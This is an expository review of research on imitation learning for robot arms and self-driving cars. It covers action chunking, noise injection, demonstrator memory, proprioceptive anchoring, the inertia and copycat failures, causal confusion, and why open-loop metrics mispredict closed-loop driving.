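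Predicting a long chunk and carrying out only its first action doesn't have this effect. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on Tool Hang, a simulated assembly task that requires precise insertion, where policies succeeded far more often when they carried out several of the predicted actions. The proof also assumes, though ordinary training doesn't guarantee it, that each chunk contains the actions a stable controller would take under some model of the system, even a wrong one.

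Many robot arms plausibly meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller moves the hand to whatever position the policy commands, but robots without such a controller may not meet it. Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

The second remedy, noise injection, works for unstable systems too. During some of the demonstrations, the robot executes the demonstrator's action plus a random disturbance, but the training data include only the action she intended. She then has to correct the resulting deviations, so the data include examples of recovery. The disturbances act through the same motors as the policy's later errors, so they push the robot furthest in the directions in which errors grow fastest, and the policy gets the most practice at correcting those errors. Zhang and colleagues proved that with noise in half of the demonstrations, the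 total error grows at most linearly with the length of the task.

In HalfCheetah demonstrations with disturbances of about 0.4 on an action scale from −1 to 1, recording the intended actions improved performance, while recording the disturbed ones severely reduced it. Some demonstrations should also stay free of noise, because noise shifts the robot away from the course it is supposed to learn. With enough noise, the method performed about as well as DAgger, even though it collects all its data before the policy acts. However, its proof requires smooth dynamics, which excludes cases like a peg catching on the rim of a hole. Random disturbances may also be unsuitable for delicate work.

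### Demonstrators who don't react only to what they see

By 2026, nearly every large robot policy used action chunking, but researchers disagreed about why it helps. Zhang and colleagues' theory applies even to a demonstrator who reacts only to the current state. But people also pause, remember what they have tried and follow plans that the cameras don't record.

Suppose a demonstrator who has reached a drawer handle always waits nine steps to make sure of her grip and pulls on the tenth. The image doesn't change while she waits, so a policy that receives only the current image can't distinguish the first waiting step from the ninth. It learns to wait with probability 0.9 and to pull with probability 0.1. In about 4% of runs, it will still be waiting after 30 steps. If it always takes the most common action, it will wait forever, because waiting leads to the same image that made it wait.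 A policy that predicts ten actions at a time avoids this, because the ten actions that follow any waiting image include the pull.

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the main reason chunking helps. They wrote a program that assembles a simulated table and chooses each action from the last two frames, which are all that their policies receive. Policies that learned from this program did best when they made a new observation after every action. They then gave the program hidden habits, such as pauses of up to 16 steps and a random number of extra alignment movements. Policies that learned from the changed program did best when they carried out several actions between observations, as did policies that learned from people. Three other simulated tasks showed the same difference between policies that learned from people and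 those that learned from demonstrators without memory.

The failures resembled that of the robot at the drawer. One policy kept lining up the table leg until time ran out, without inserting it. In another task, the robot kept switching between pushing a block to the right and moving around it to push it up. A demonstrator might have made each of these movements in the same situation, so the robot was in lock-in without having entered any unfamiliar state.

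To see how much growing errors matter, Zeng and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations on the table task. More demonstrations cover more situations, so there should be less drift. With 100 demonstrations from the program without memory, policies did best when they carried out four actions at a time. With 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, longer chunks no longer had an advantage, and adding data changed the best length only slightly. They conclude that growing errors are decisive only when data are scarce. But the best chunk length measures drift only indirectly, because a policy could drift often and still do best by looking at every step, if looking helps it correct itself.

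The result also conflicts with the Tool Hang experiment, where chunking helped even though the demonstrator was a deterministic policy that used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the 100 demonstrations in that experiment were too few. They also note that the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time. If the training data contain only successful runs, whether an action is included depends on the whole run, which can make even this demonstrator's actions appear to depend on earlier steps.

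### Matching chunks with old observations

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues asked whether a robot needs to carry out chunks at all. They compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. They tested both mainly on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and also on tasks from Robomimic, another simulated benchmark. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the best chunk length or delay for each task.

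| Task | One step at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Surprisingly, old information works better than new, partly because of how the human demonstrators acted. On Libero-90, an observation from about ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current observation did. In one example, the person paused at a drawer handle, and the one-step policy's error rose sharply at that point.

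With chunks or delays, an error also takes longer to come back to the policy as an input, so it passes through the loop fewer times. An old observation comes from a time when the robot had drifted less, so it looks more like the demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues proved that under certain smoothness conditions, the error of a policy that acts on the current observation at every step can grow by a factor of 2^H over H steps. With a delay or chunk length of k, the bound is (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and k = 10, that is about 10^10 instead of 10^30. Neither number is a realistic forecast for a robot arm, and if the commands are absolute positions that the arm reaches almost at once, the growth is only quadratic.

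On the three Robomimic tasks in the table, a fixed delay performed worse than chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to an ensemble effect. A policy that predicts chunks learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the one before it, and so on, so it is in effect several predictors. To use them all without executing chunks, the researchers chose a delay at random at every step. This recovered most of the performance lost with the fixed delay, and on three tasks with a real arm it matched or beat chunking. Combining several separately trained policies worked even better, raising success from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport and from 75.2% to 87.6% on Tool Hang.

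On Tool Hang, averaging the predictions for different delays gave only 42.2%, against 71.8% for choosing among them at random. Ensembles usually work by averaging, so the word "ensemble" may not describe the whole mechanism. The randomness itself seems to help, possibly by breaking up repetitions like the endless aligning, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

Lazzati and colleagues also have evidence against human habits as the main explanation. Across the 90 tasks, chunking's advantage was only weakly related to how much an old observation improved the prediction of the demonstrator's actions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the measure averages over whole demonstrations, so a pause of a few steps barely changes it, even if that pause determines whether the robot ever opens the drawer. Delays also have limits: they matched chunking at 15 to 20 actions per second,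 but not at 50 to 60.

### Unlimited data and longer memories

Growing errors seem to matter even when demonstrations are unlimited. Park and Levine tested this with programs that imitate properties of human demonstrations, including smooth variation and plans that persist over time. The programs generated up to 200,000 steps per second on a single graphics processor, so the policies could train on a continuous stream of new data. On two tasks, policies that took a new observation at every step still failed almost completely, while policies that carried out 25 actions between observations did well.

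Park and Levine then made the demonstrator choose a new plan at every step, so that its actions no longer depended on earlier ones. The gap between the two kinds of policy shrank but didn't close. They conclude that growing errors and the demonstrator's memory may both contribute. Even unlimited demonstrations can't replace recovery data here, because the demonstrations are deliberately narrow and contain few large deviations.

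If the missing information is in the past, giving the policy more past frames should help, and Zeng and colleagues found that it did. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden habits, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of runs. The best two-frame policy carried out six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6%. They also had a real robot shake a single pill out of a bottle, a task in which it must stop as soon as one pill falls. The best two-frame policy carried out eight actions at a time and succeeded in 75% of runs, while the best eight-frame policy carried out two and succeeded in 90%. With 20 runs per setting, that difference could be due to chance.

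Park and Levine, by contrast, found that policies with a history of 25 states predicted the demonstrator's actions better but did worse at the task, even with unlimited data. One possible reason is that the policies learned to copy their own previous actions. Another is that a longer history gives the input more ways to differ from the demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues used a network designed for long histories, with separate encoders for recent and older images, and sometimes withheld the recent images during training. They also saw performance fall on the real robot when they increased the history from 8 frames to 12. So a longer memory can replace chunking, but it isn't yet a dependable remedy.

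### Whether errors die out within a chunk

The proof for chunking requires errors to shrink while the robot acts without new observations. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this directly in twelve simulated tasks. At many points in a run, Goyal added a small error to one action, matching the size of the policy's typical prediction error, then replayed the following actions unchanged and measured how far the robot ended up from its original course. If the trend was statistically clear, Goyal counted a deviation as growing when the fitted rate implied that it at least doubled, and as shrinking when the rate implied that it at least halved.

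Over 24 steps, deviations grew at 3% to 31% of the points, depending on the task, and shrank at no more than 5.5%. At the rest, the change was too small or too uncertain to count. Over eight steps, deviations grew at 40% to 85% of the points. They typically grew quickly during the first few steps and then levelled off.

The early increase doesn't contradict the stability condition, which allows a gap to grow at first. The lack of any later decrease is more of a problem. One possible cause is that a command to move 1 cm to the left preserves an earlier offset, whereas a command to go to a fixed point cancels it. If a deviation takes 24 steps to halve, undoing a fivefold overreaction would take chunks of about 56 steps, but most of the policies in the study produced chunks of eight. So the theorem probably isn't the main explanation for why chunking works on these tasks. The levelling off is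 also evidence against exponential growth, at least while the policy isn't reacting.

Goyal also let the policy take a new observation at every step after the added error. This often stopped the deviation from growing but rarely made it shrink. Depending on the task, the deviation clearly shrank at only 3 to 88 points, compared with hundreds where it didn't. New observations give a policy the chance to correct an error, but these policies had learned mostly from demonstrations without such errors. Goyal recommends training them explicitly on disturbed states.

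### Practice in getting back

Corrections on the policy's own runs provide such training, and Zeng and colleagues tried them on the table task. They started with policies trained on 200 demonstrations and ran three rounds of human-gated DAgger, each adding 40 corrections. For each failed run, they marked the moment to step in, reset the simulation to that moment and recorded how the demonstrator would have continued. The corrections mainly fixed basic errors, such as missed insertions and failures to screw in the leg.

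The corrections didn't stop the endless aligning in policies that had learned from the program with hidden habits. They came from the same program and contained the same pauses, so they may have strengthened the pattern. DAgger's first condition fails here because no policy that receives two frames can predict an action that depends on how long the demonstrator has been waiting, no matter which states the data cover. On-policy corrections help a robot that doesn't know what to do in a new situation, but one that can't tell two situations apart needs a longer memory, longer chunks or a more consistent demonstrator.

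Reinforcement learning also trains a policy in the situations that its own actions lead to, but it rewards results instead of agreement with a person. A robot that waits at the drawer forever gets no reward, so training discourages waiting. Zeng and colleagues observe that the best policies from reinforcement learning choose new actions as often as possible and don't need long chunks. This suggests that looking often is harmful in behaviour cloning mainly because of the data, and that feedback from the robot's own actions becomes useful once the policy has learned to use it. Such training still depends on what the robot perceives, and a robot that misjudges where the peg is can make a good movement towards the wrong place.

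## A robot arm that misreads where an object is

To pick up a can, a robot arm needs an estimate of the can's position, which usually comes from a camera and is often some millimetres off. One common remedy is to train the policy on noisy positions so that it learns not to rely on them fully. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured how strongly policies discount such readings and found that discounting them does little to protect against errors once the policy itself is moving the arm.

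The study used two simulated tasks with 200 human demonstrations each. In Square, the arm fits a nut over a peg, and in Can, it moves a can into a bin. Malili added random noise to the object's position in every training observation but left the demonstrated actions unchanged. The policies, trained by behaviour cloning, therefore had to reproduce the movements of a person who had seen where the object really was.

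The policy also receives the position of the robot's hand, without noise. In the demonstrations, this is good evidence of where the object is, because the person was steering the hand towards it. If the hand has moved 20 cm to the left and is coming down, the can is probably underneath. Malili calls the estimate a policy can make this way a proprioceptive anchor. Proprioception is a robot's sensing of its own state, such as its joint angles and gripper opening.

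### How much weight a noisy reading gets

Suppose the anchor puts the can at 100 mm along the table and the camera reading puts it at 110 mm. The policy's estimate will lie somewhere between the two, a fraction α of the way from the anchor to the reading. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined error is

(1 − α)²V + α²s².

Here V is the variance of the anchor's error and s² is the variance of the noise in the reading. The sum is smallest when

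α = V/(V + s²).

A precise anchor has a small V, so the reading gets little weight. With a weight of 0.25, the estimate in the example is 102.5 mm.

To measure the weight that trained policies give the reading, Malili shifted it by 5 mm in each direction and compared the change in planned movement with that of a policy trained without noise. On Square, with noise of 12 mm (one standard deviation), diffusion policies, which are networks that produce actions by gradually refining random ones, responded 23% as much as the policy trained without noise. Solving the formula for V gives an anchor error of about 6.5 mm, since 6.5²/(6.5² + 12²) is about 0.23.

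The classical formula for regression on noisy inputs has the same form but takes V from the demonstrations. A linear model that predicts the nut's position from the arm's state is off by about 30 mm, which gives a weight of 0.86. Malili registered this prediction before training the policies, and it was badly wrong. The policies behaved as if their anchor were more than four times as precise as the linear model.

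Part of that precision may not carry over to new situations. When Malili trained a simpler network on 200, 100 and 50 demonstrations, the weight on the reading fell from 0.60 to 0.50 to 0.36. With few examples, a network can learn a tighter relation between arm and object than holds in new situations, and so give the reading too little weight.

Once V is known from policies trained at one noise level, the anchor formula gives the weight at any other. Malili wrote down ten such predictions, covering both tasks, both kinds of network and four new noise levels, before training the policies that would test them. Their mean error was 0.025, compared with 0.37 for the classical formula. On Square with 24 mm of noise, for example, the measured weight was 0.09 for diffusion policies and 0.32 for the simpler networks. The anchor formula predicted 0.07 and 0.30, while the classical formula predicted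 0.60 for both because it depends only on the data.

A policy without any anchor could also get a low weight by overestimating the noise and pulling every estimate towards the average object position, but the measurements rule this out. Even with an accurate reading, such a policy's estimate would end up 37% to 75% of the way to the average, and the measured pull was at most about 5%.

### What changes when the policy moves the arm

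In a demonstration, the hand's position depends on where the can really is, because the person can see it, but in use it depends on the policy's own earlier estimates. If every reading is 10 mm too far to the right, the policy moves the hand slightly to the right, and the hand's new position then seems to confirm that the can is there. Using the hand's position as a reference now repeats the earlier mistake instead of correcting it. Driving systems can make a similar error by treating their own past actions as evidence about the road.

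A simplified calculation illustrates the effect. It is not a model of the policies in the study. Suppose the hand moves to the estimated position at every step, so that the next anchor is simply the last estimate, and suppose the reading gets a weight of one quarter. The error in millimetres then follows

e(t+1) = 0.75 · e(t) + 2.5.

The estimate is off by 2.5 mm after one step, 4.4 mm after two and 9.4 mm after ten. Because the growth factor is below 1, the error levels off, here at 10 mm. The loop removes the protection that the anchor appeared to give, though it doesn't make the error larger than the one in the reading.

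Malili makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on this recursion. Until the gripper touches something, a policy whose readings are 10 mm off gets the same inputs as if the readings were accurate and the can stood 10 mm further along. It can't respond differently to the two cases, so if it adjusts its reach when the can has moved, it will make the same adjustment when the reading is false.

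To test this, Malili kept a 10 mm offset in the readings for the whole run and measured where the hand was when the gripper started to close. The test was informative for 15 of the 24 noise-trained policies, which were competent enough and had a low enough weight. All 15 shifted their aim by more than their weight implied. Eight of them followed the offset fully, which the study defined as shifting by at least 80% of it.

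The other seven lay in between. Three of them were simpler networks, and when Malili also moved the real object, they followed it only 60% to 81% of the way. They responded weakly to any change, true or false, so their in-between results need not mean they had any protection against false readings. Malili did not repeat this check for the other four, which were diffusion policies, so those may have kept some real protection.

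If the readings in the illustration have independent random errors of 12 mm instead of a lasting offset, the estimate's error settles at about 4.5 mm, because errors to the left and right partly cancel. Taking more readings doesn't reduce the offset from a camera that somebody has knocked out of place. In the simulations, policies trained without noise also averaged out errors that changed quickly, probably because the hand's final position depends on several successive chunks of actions. Malili found no good evidence that training with noise increased this averaging.

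### Low weight and failed grasps

Diffusion policies that gave the reading less weight also failed more often, even with perfect readings. The table shows their results on Can.

| Noise in training (mm) | Weight on the reading | Success with perfect readings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 88 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 76 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 65 |
| 18 | 0.14 | 38 |
| 24 | 0.09 | 22 |

The 9 mm and 18 mm rows come from a separate test. Malili measured the weights of these policies and predicted success rates of 76% and 40% before running them. The weight is therefore a useful warning sign, but it may not be the cause. A prediction from the amount of training noise alone was just as accurate, because the weight and the noise changed together.

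Slow correction is one way a low weight could cause failures. An anchor is never exactly right, so the policy needs readings to bring the hand to the object. In the illustration, a weight of 0.09 moves the estimate only about 60% of the way to a correct reading in ten steps. For the simpler networks, however, weight and success were only weakly related.

Training on noisy positions also did not reliably help when the readings were noisy. With 12 mm of random noise during use, the noise-trained diffusion policies succeeded 12 to 72 percentage points less often on Can than policies trained on clean positions. On Square, however, noisy training raised the simpler networks' success rates by 17 to 30 points.

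All of these results come from two simulated tasks, with synthetic noise added to numerical positions and two training runs per setting. Malili leaves open whether the formula holds for policies that work from images. Some evidence suggests that such policies can tolerate one kind of lasting error. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) trains a policy on images from several cameras together with the cameras' positions. Adding errors to those positions, with standard deviations of 50 mm and 5 degrees, and holding them fixed for a whole run lowered success only from 52.6% to 50.4%. The images were still correct, so the policy could probably still see where the hand was relative to the object, whereas the policies in Malili's study had no such second source.

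### Policies that follow the arm and ignore the object

The anchor formula describes a policy that gives the camera less weight because its readings are noisy. Policies can also neglect a clear image. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made a real robot close its gripper too early, beside the cup it was supposed to pick up. The gripper's state looked like that of a successful grasp, but the camera images the policy received showed the cup still on the table. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot carried on to the goal with nothing in its gripper.

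When Li and colleagues replaced the robot's state with zeros, the robot went on to the goal in only 17 trials and returned to the cup in 33. But success in normal runs fell from 70% to 40%. They conclude that the state contains information that vision can't replace. The drop could also have occurred simply because the policy had learned to use an input that was then removed.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained policies without the proprioceptive state from the start. Their robot learned to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high. With the state as an input, the policy succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none at 72 cm or 90 cm. When the researchers corrected the state by hand for the new height, the policy succeeded every time, so the failure came from the state and not from an inability to see the pen.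 A policy trained without the state succeeded in all 30 trials at 72 cm but in only 17 at 90 cm. Adding wide-angle cameras above and below the hand raised the number of successes at 90 cm to 29.

Malili's formula suggests a reason. The table's height never changed in the training data, so the arm's own height was enough to determine the hand's height above the table. For height, V and the weight on what the camera shows are then both almost zero. But the formula is unreliable in this extreme case. On an axis along which the nut hardly moved, Malili's diffusion policies gave the reading a weight of 0.37, when a well-calibrated anchor would have allowed at most 0.05.

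Training can favour the state over the image. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out that a closing gripper changes a few pixels in an image but shows up directly as a number in the state. A network can reduce its training error fastest by using the number, and it then learns less from the image. To find out when this matters, they let a vision-only policy carry out an assembly task and replaced its actions for ten steps with those of a policy that also received the state. The switch did little harm during a steady movement, but much more when the robot had to locate its next target and so most needed the image.

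Across eight simulated tasks, policies with vision alone succeeded 73% of the time on average, and adding the state reduced this to 63%. Lu and colleagues then weakened the training signal to the part of the network that processes the state, mainly at moments when the demonstrated movement changed, and success rose to 81%. So the state is useful if it doesn't displace vision during training.

A robot's starting pose can have a similar effect. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, found that a humanoid robot in one starting pose repeatedly favoured its right hand for an apple on its left. Swapping the values of selected arm joints between two poses changed which hand it preferred. For one pose with a low success rate, adding demonstrations from nearby starting poses raised success from 30% to 75%.

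Li and colleagues added a separate vision-language model that uses the current images to describe the task's progress, for instance that an object is no longer in the gripper. Its output adjusts how the policy processes its visual input. On eight simulated tasks in which objects fell, changed places or started somewhere new, the success rate rose from 36% to 59%.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the arm

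Malili suggests, but did not test, three ways to make the anchor less harmful: corrupting or hiding the arm's state during training, collecting corrections on the policy's own runs, and using many more demonstrations. Lu and colleagues provide indirect evidence for the first, since randomly hiding the state raised average success in their eight tasks from 63% to 73%. *Recovering the View* (2026) uses the same method for a robot that moves its own camera, so that the policy learns to respond to a blocked view instead of memorizing which camera movement goes with which arm position.

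These methods make a policy more responsive to camera input, which doesn't help if that input is wrong. If the inputs match those for an object in another place, training on them can't reveal the offset unless the object couldn't plausibly be there. The policy needs another source of evidence whose errors are different from the camera's.

A wrist camera or a touch sensor can provide one. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, compared the two on a real arm that already had other cameras, keeping the demonstrations and training method the same. The table gives success rates in per cent over 60 trials.

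| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22 | 50 | 82 | 72 |
| Inserting a plug | 15 | 33 | 47 | 50 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22 | 47 | 72 | 65 |

Touch helped more than the wrist camera on all three tasks. On simpler placement tasks, where the arm already had a wrist camera, touch added at most 13 points. Yang and colleagues didn't deliberately give the arm a false object position, so the experiment shows the general value of additional evidence, but not how well that evidence corrects an offset.

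A test in *TacPrint* (2026) comes closer to that. A robot hand closed on an object that was too near the edge of its fingertip. With a sensor that only detected contact, the hand lifted the object in 4 of 20 trials. With a dense map of the contact, it could detect which way the object was off-centre and shift before lifting, and it succeeded in 17. A sensor that only confirms contact would leave the robot's wrong estimate of the object's position uncorrected. If the hand misses the object completely, touch can only show that nothing is there.

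A second camera also introduces errors. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026), the success rate of policies trained with a wrist camera fell by 33 percentage points when the target appeared 10 cm out of place in that camera's view, and by 56 points when the view was blocked. A policy that has learned to depend on the wrist camera may follow it even when the other cameras show the target somewhere else.

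If the offset comes from a camera that has moved, recalibrating the camera removes it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard No More*, do this without using a special target or interrupting the robot's work. Their program uses the measured joint angles to calculate what the arm should look like from many possible camera positions, and compares the results with the camera's depth images. A wrong camera position may fit one image by chance, but it soon stops fitting as the arm moves. The arm's state is good evidence here because the program uses it to locate the arm rather than an object.

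After the researchers moved the camera by 6 to 55 cm, the program's error fell below 3 cm within four images in 23 of 25 recordings. On a real robot, its median error after eight movements was 1.5 cm. That is accurate enough to correct for a hard knock to the camera, but the error is still larger than the 10 mm offset that misled the policies in Malili's simulations. The program also can't yet detect when it has too little evidence, and it takes about 11 seconds to process each new image.

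## A driving system that treats its own past actions as evidence

A car stops at a red light. When the light turns green, the road ahead is clear, but the car does not move before the test runs out of time. Codevilla, López and colleagues named this failure the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Their policy received a camera image, a route command such as "turn left" and the car's own speed. In the demonstrations, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary in the next frame, so behaviour cloning taught the policy to predict from low speed that the car should stay still.

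Predicting that a stopped car will stay stopped works very well on recorded data. If a driver waits at a light for 30 seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second, the recording contains about 300 frames of standing still and one in which the driver pulls away. A policy that always predicts standstill is right on more than 99% of these frames. But when the same policy controls the car, its error on the one remaining frame keeps the car from pulling away. The speed remains zero, so the policy predicts standstill again at the next frame.

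For the robot that waited forever at a drawer handle, the images didn't show when to pull. The driving policy's camera does show the green light, but the policy ignores it because the car's speed alone predicts the driver's action almost as well and is easier to learn from.

More data didn't fix the problem. Codevilla and colleagues trained policies in a driving simulator on 10 or 100 hours of demonstrations from one town, then tested them in an empty second town in unfamiliar weather. With the larger dataset, the success rate fell from 90.7% to 55.3%, and the share of runs that ended in a timeout rose from 4% to 42%. Inertia doesn't explain every timeout, but a separate count of cars that stood still for at least the last eight seconds also rose with the amount of data. The researchers argue that extra hours of driving mostly repeat common behaviour and so strengthen the shortcut. But in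 the second town under familiar weather, timeouts fell from 12.7% to 7.7% with the larger dataset.

### Policies that drive worse with more information

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) called the general fault causal confusion, which means mistaking something that merely accompanies an expert's action for its cause. In their example, a camera inside a car records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can fit the recordings by braking when the light is on, but on the road it then never brakes for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking. Covering the dashboard improves the policy, since it then has to learn from the road.

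De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the fault by adding the previous action to the inputs of policies for five simulated tasks, including three Atari games. They compared these policies with others trained on the same demonstrations without the previous action. Both kinds had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. But when the policies performed the tasks themselves, those with the extra input needed many more training demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the other policies did but scored lower.

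They also pointed to an earlier driving experiment in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't. But when it drove, it covered about half as much distance as the other policy, needed 2.9 interventions compared with 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) traced the error more narrowly to reliance on the previous action in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. A policy that receives two successive frames can infer what the driver just did and predict more of the same. They called this the copycat problem. It should arise when an expert's actions change slowly and the observations reveal the previous action.

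Their test used only a log of actions. For six simulated robots, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. If a policy copies its own past actions, they should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were for all six robots. For a one-legged hopping robot, the error in predicting the policy's actions was about an eighth of the error in predicting the expert's. Policies whose actions were more predictable, relative to the expert's, also tended to earn less reward, and some simulated running robots never started to move. Predictability alone doesn't prove copying, because a policy that averages over many demonstrations may also act more smoothly than the expert, although it's harder to explain the robots that never moved that way.

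### A choice that counts as evidence

The policies in these experiments learned the wrong rule, but *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model can be misled by its own actions even if it has learned the demonstrations perfectly. A passenger who sees the driver brake for no visible reason can infer that the driver has noticed something. If the passenger then takes the wheel and brakes by mistake, she learns nothing about the road from it. A model that predicts the next action from the history would treat its own mistaken braking as evidence about the road, because its actions enter the history in the same form as an expert's. The paper calls the resulting false beliefs self-delusions.

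Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The model has learned from experts who knew where the prize was. In the original version the experts are always right, but the argument also works for experts who pick the right box 90% of the time. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so after watching an expert pick box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | expert picks box 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

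Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it would an expert's, its belief that the prize is in box 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 before anyone has opened a box. If it had picked box 2, it would have become just as confident that the prize was there.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(pick box 1) in causal inference, meaning an action set from outside the process that the model learned to predict. The factors 0.9 and 0.1 describe how informed experts choose, so they drop out of the calculation, and the belief stays at 0.5. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. In general, it may learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

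Opening the box ends the delusion in this example, but in a longer task the delusion can grow. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, where the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The experts choose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the model conditions on its own choice, the odds that the chosen machine is the best, rather than any particular other machine, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of three, so they still double over a losing round.

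In one simulated run, the model chose the same poor machine in 19 of 20 rounds and never tried the best one. Two of the three runs shown settled on a wrong machine. When the model treated its choices as interventions, all three runs moved to the best machine after some rounds of trying others. In effect, this model draws one guess about the best machine from its current beliefs, acts as an expert would if that guess were correct, and updates its beliefs only on the payout, so its uncertainty leads it to explore.

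The problem disappears if the experts' choices don't depend on anything hidden from the model. For example, if each box has a label that both the expert and the model can read, the expert's choice adds no information, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. If the observations reveal almost everything the expert knew, the difference is negligible.

By this standard, an ideal model wouldn't get stuck at the traffic light, since the light is in the image. The stuck car has learned a poor rule, which better training could in principle fix. But if a driver slows because of something in a mirror that the camera can't see, even a perfect model of that driving could take its own accidental braking as a sign of danger. More recordings of the same kind would not help.

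Ortega and colleagues propose training the model by letting it act and then having an informed expert supply the action she would have taken. DAgger collects similar data, but to cover unfamiliar situations. In Ortega and colleagues' method, the expert is needed even if the model already predicts her actions perfectly in every situation. They regarded training from recordings alone as an open problem. Once the model's choice differs from the expert's, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

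### Why recorded driving hides the fault

In a test on recorded driving, the previous action in the input is always the human's, so it remains good evidence of what the human does next. Suppose a policy with inertia is at a green light and wrongly predicts for one frame that the car will stay still. The recorded car pulls away, the next input shows it moving, and the policy correctly predicts that it will keep moving. The test records one small error, but a real car driven by the policy would have stayed stopped and blocked the junction.

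A policy with lower prediction error can even behave worse. Wen and colleagues compared two policies for the hopping robot, an ordinary one and one trained to rely less on the previous action. The second had more than ten times the error on held-out demonstrations but earned more than twice the reward.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop and closed-loop scores for the same driving systems. The traditional open-loop score is the distance between the planned path and the path the human took. Across seven systems, it had no statistically significant relation to the closed-loop driving score, which combines progress along a route with penalties for collisions and other infractions. UniAD had the smallest path error, 0.73, and a driving score of 38. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92, but a higher driving score,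 66.

A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, checks a four-second plan for collisions, departures from the road and lack of progress. Its ranking of eight systems had a rank correlation of 0.90 with their closed-loop ranking. The progress part of the score was a better predictor than the collision part (0.83 against 0.45). One cautious system, SafeDrive, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly lowers the score. With only eight systems, these correlations are imprecise. NAVSIM replays the other cars from a recording, and the policy never acts on the results of its own plan, so the test can't reproduce a car getting stuck after it fails to restart.

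A gap between the two kinds of score doesn't by itself show that a policy copies its own actions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives other reasons for such gaps, including that open-loop scores penalise acceptable alternatives to the human's path and that recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. More direct evidence is that systems can get competitive scores without any view of the road, using only the car's own motion and a route command. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites this result, describes such shortcuts as still an open problem, and adds that language models in driving systems may introduce others.

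*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) reports a related gap in household robots that help without being asked. Methods that had looked strong against fixed records of human behaviour performed far worse with a simulated person who adapts to what the robot does, and some created more work than they saved.

### The same past with a different destination

In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a closed-loop test in which repeating the past often leads to the wrong place. They took 3,888 scenes from real driving and kept the first second of each. They gave the car additional destinations, such as one that required a left turn where the human had gone straight. This produced 9,096 cases, many with identical histories but different correct actions.

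A planner trained by imitation reached its destination in 51.0% of the original scenes and 20.6% of the new cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the planner proposes six paths and chose among them without information about the destination. When Zhou and colleagues always picked the path that ended nearest the destination, it completed 30.8%. They then combined the planner's learned features with reinforcement learning, which rewarded progress and arrival and penalised collisions, jerky driving and leaving the road. The table shows how the runs ended, in per cent.

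| Outcome | Imitation | Imitation with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 30.8 | 49.6 |
| Stuck | 44.7 | 1.3 |
| Collided | 15.6 | 22.3 |
| Left the road | 8.9 | 26.8 |

The combined planner almost never got stuck, but collisions and departures from the road together rose from 24.5% to 49.1%. Part of this increase is probably unavoidable, because a car that stands still can't drive off the road. "Stuck" covers every run that ended without the car arriving, colliding or leaving the road, so it includes cars that moved too slowly or went the wrong way. Reinforcement learning without the imitation features completed only 4.1% of the cases, so imitation still contributed most of the skill.

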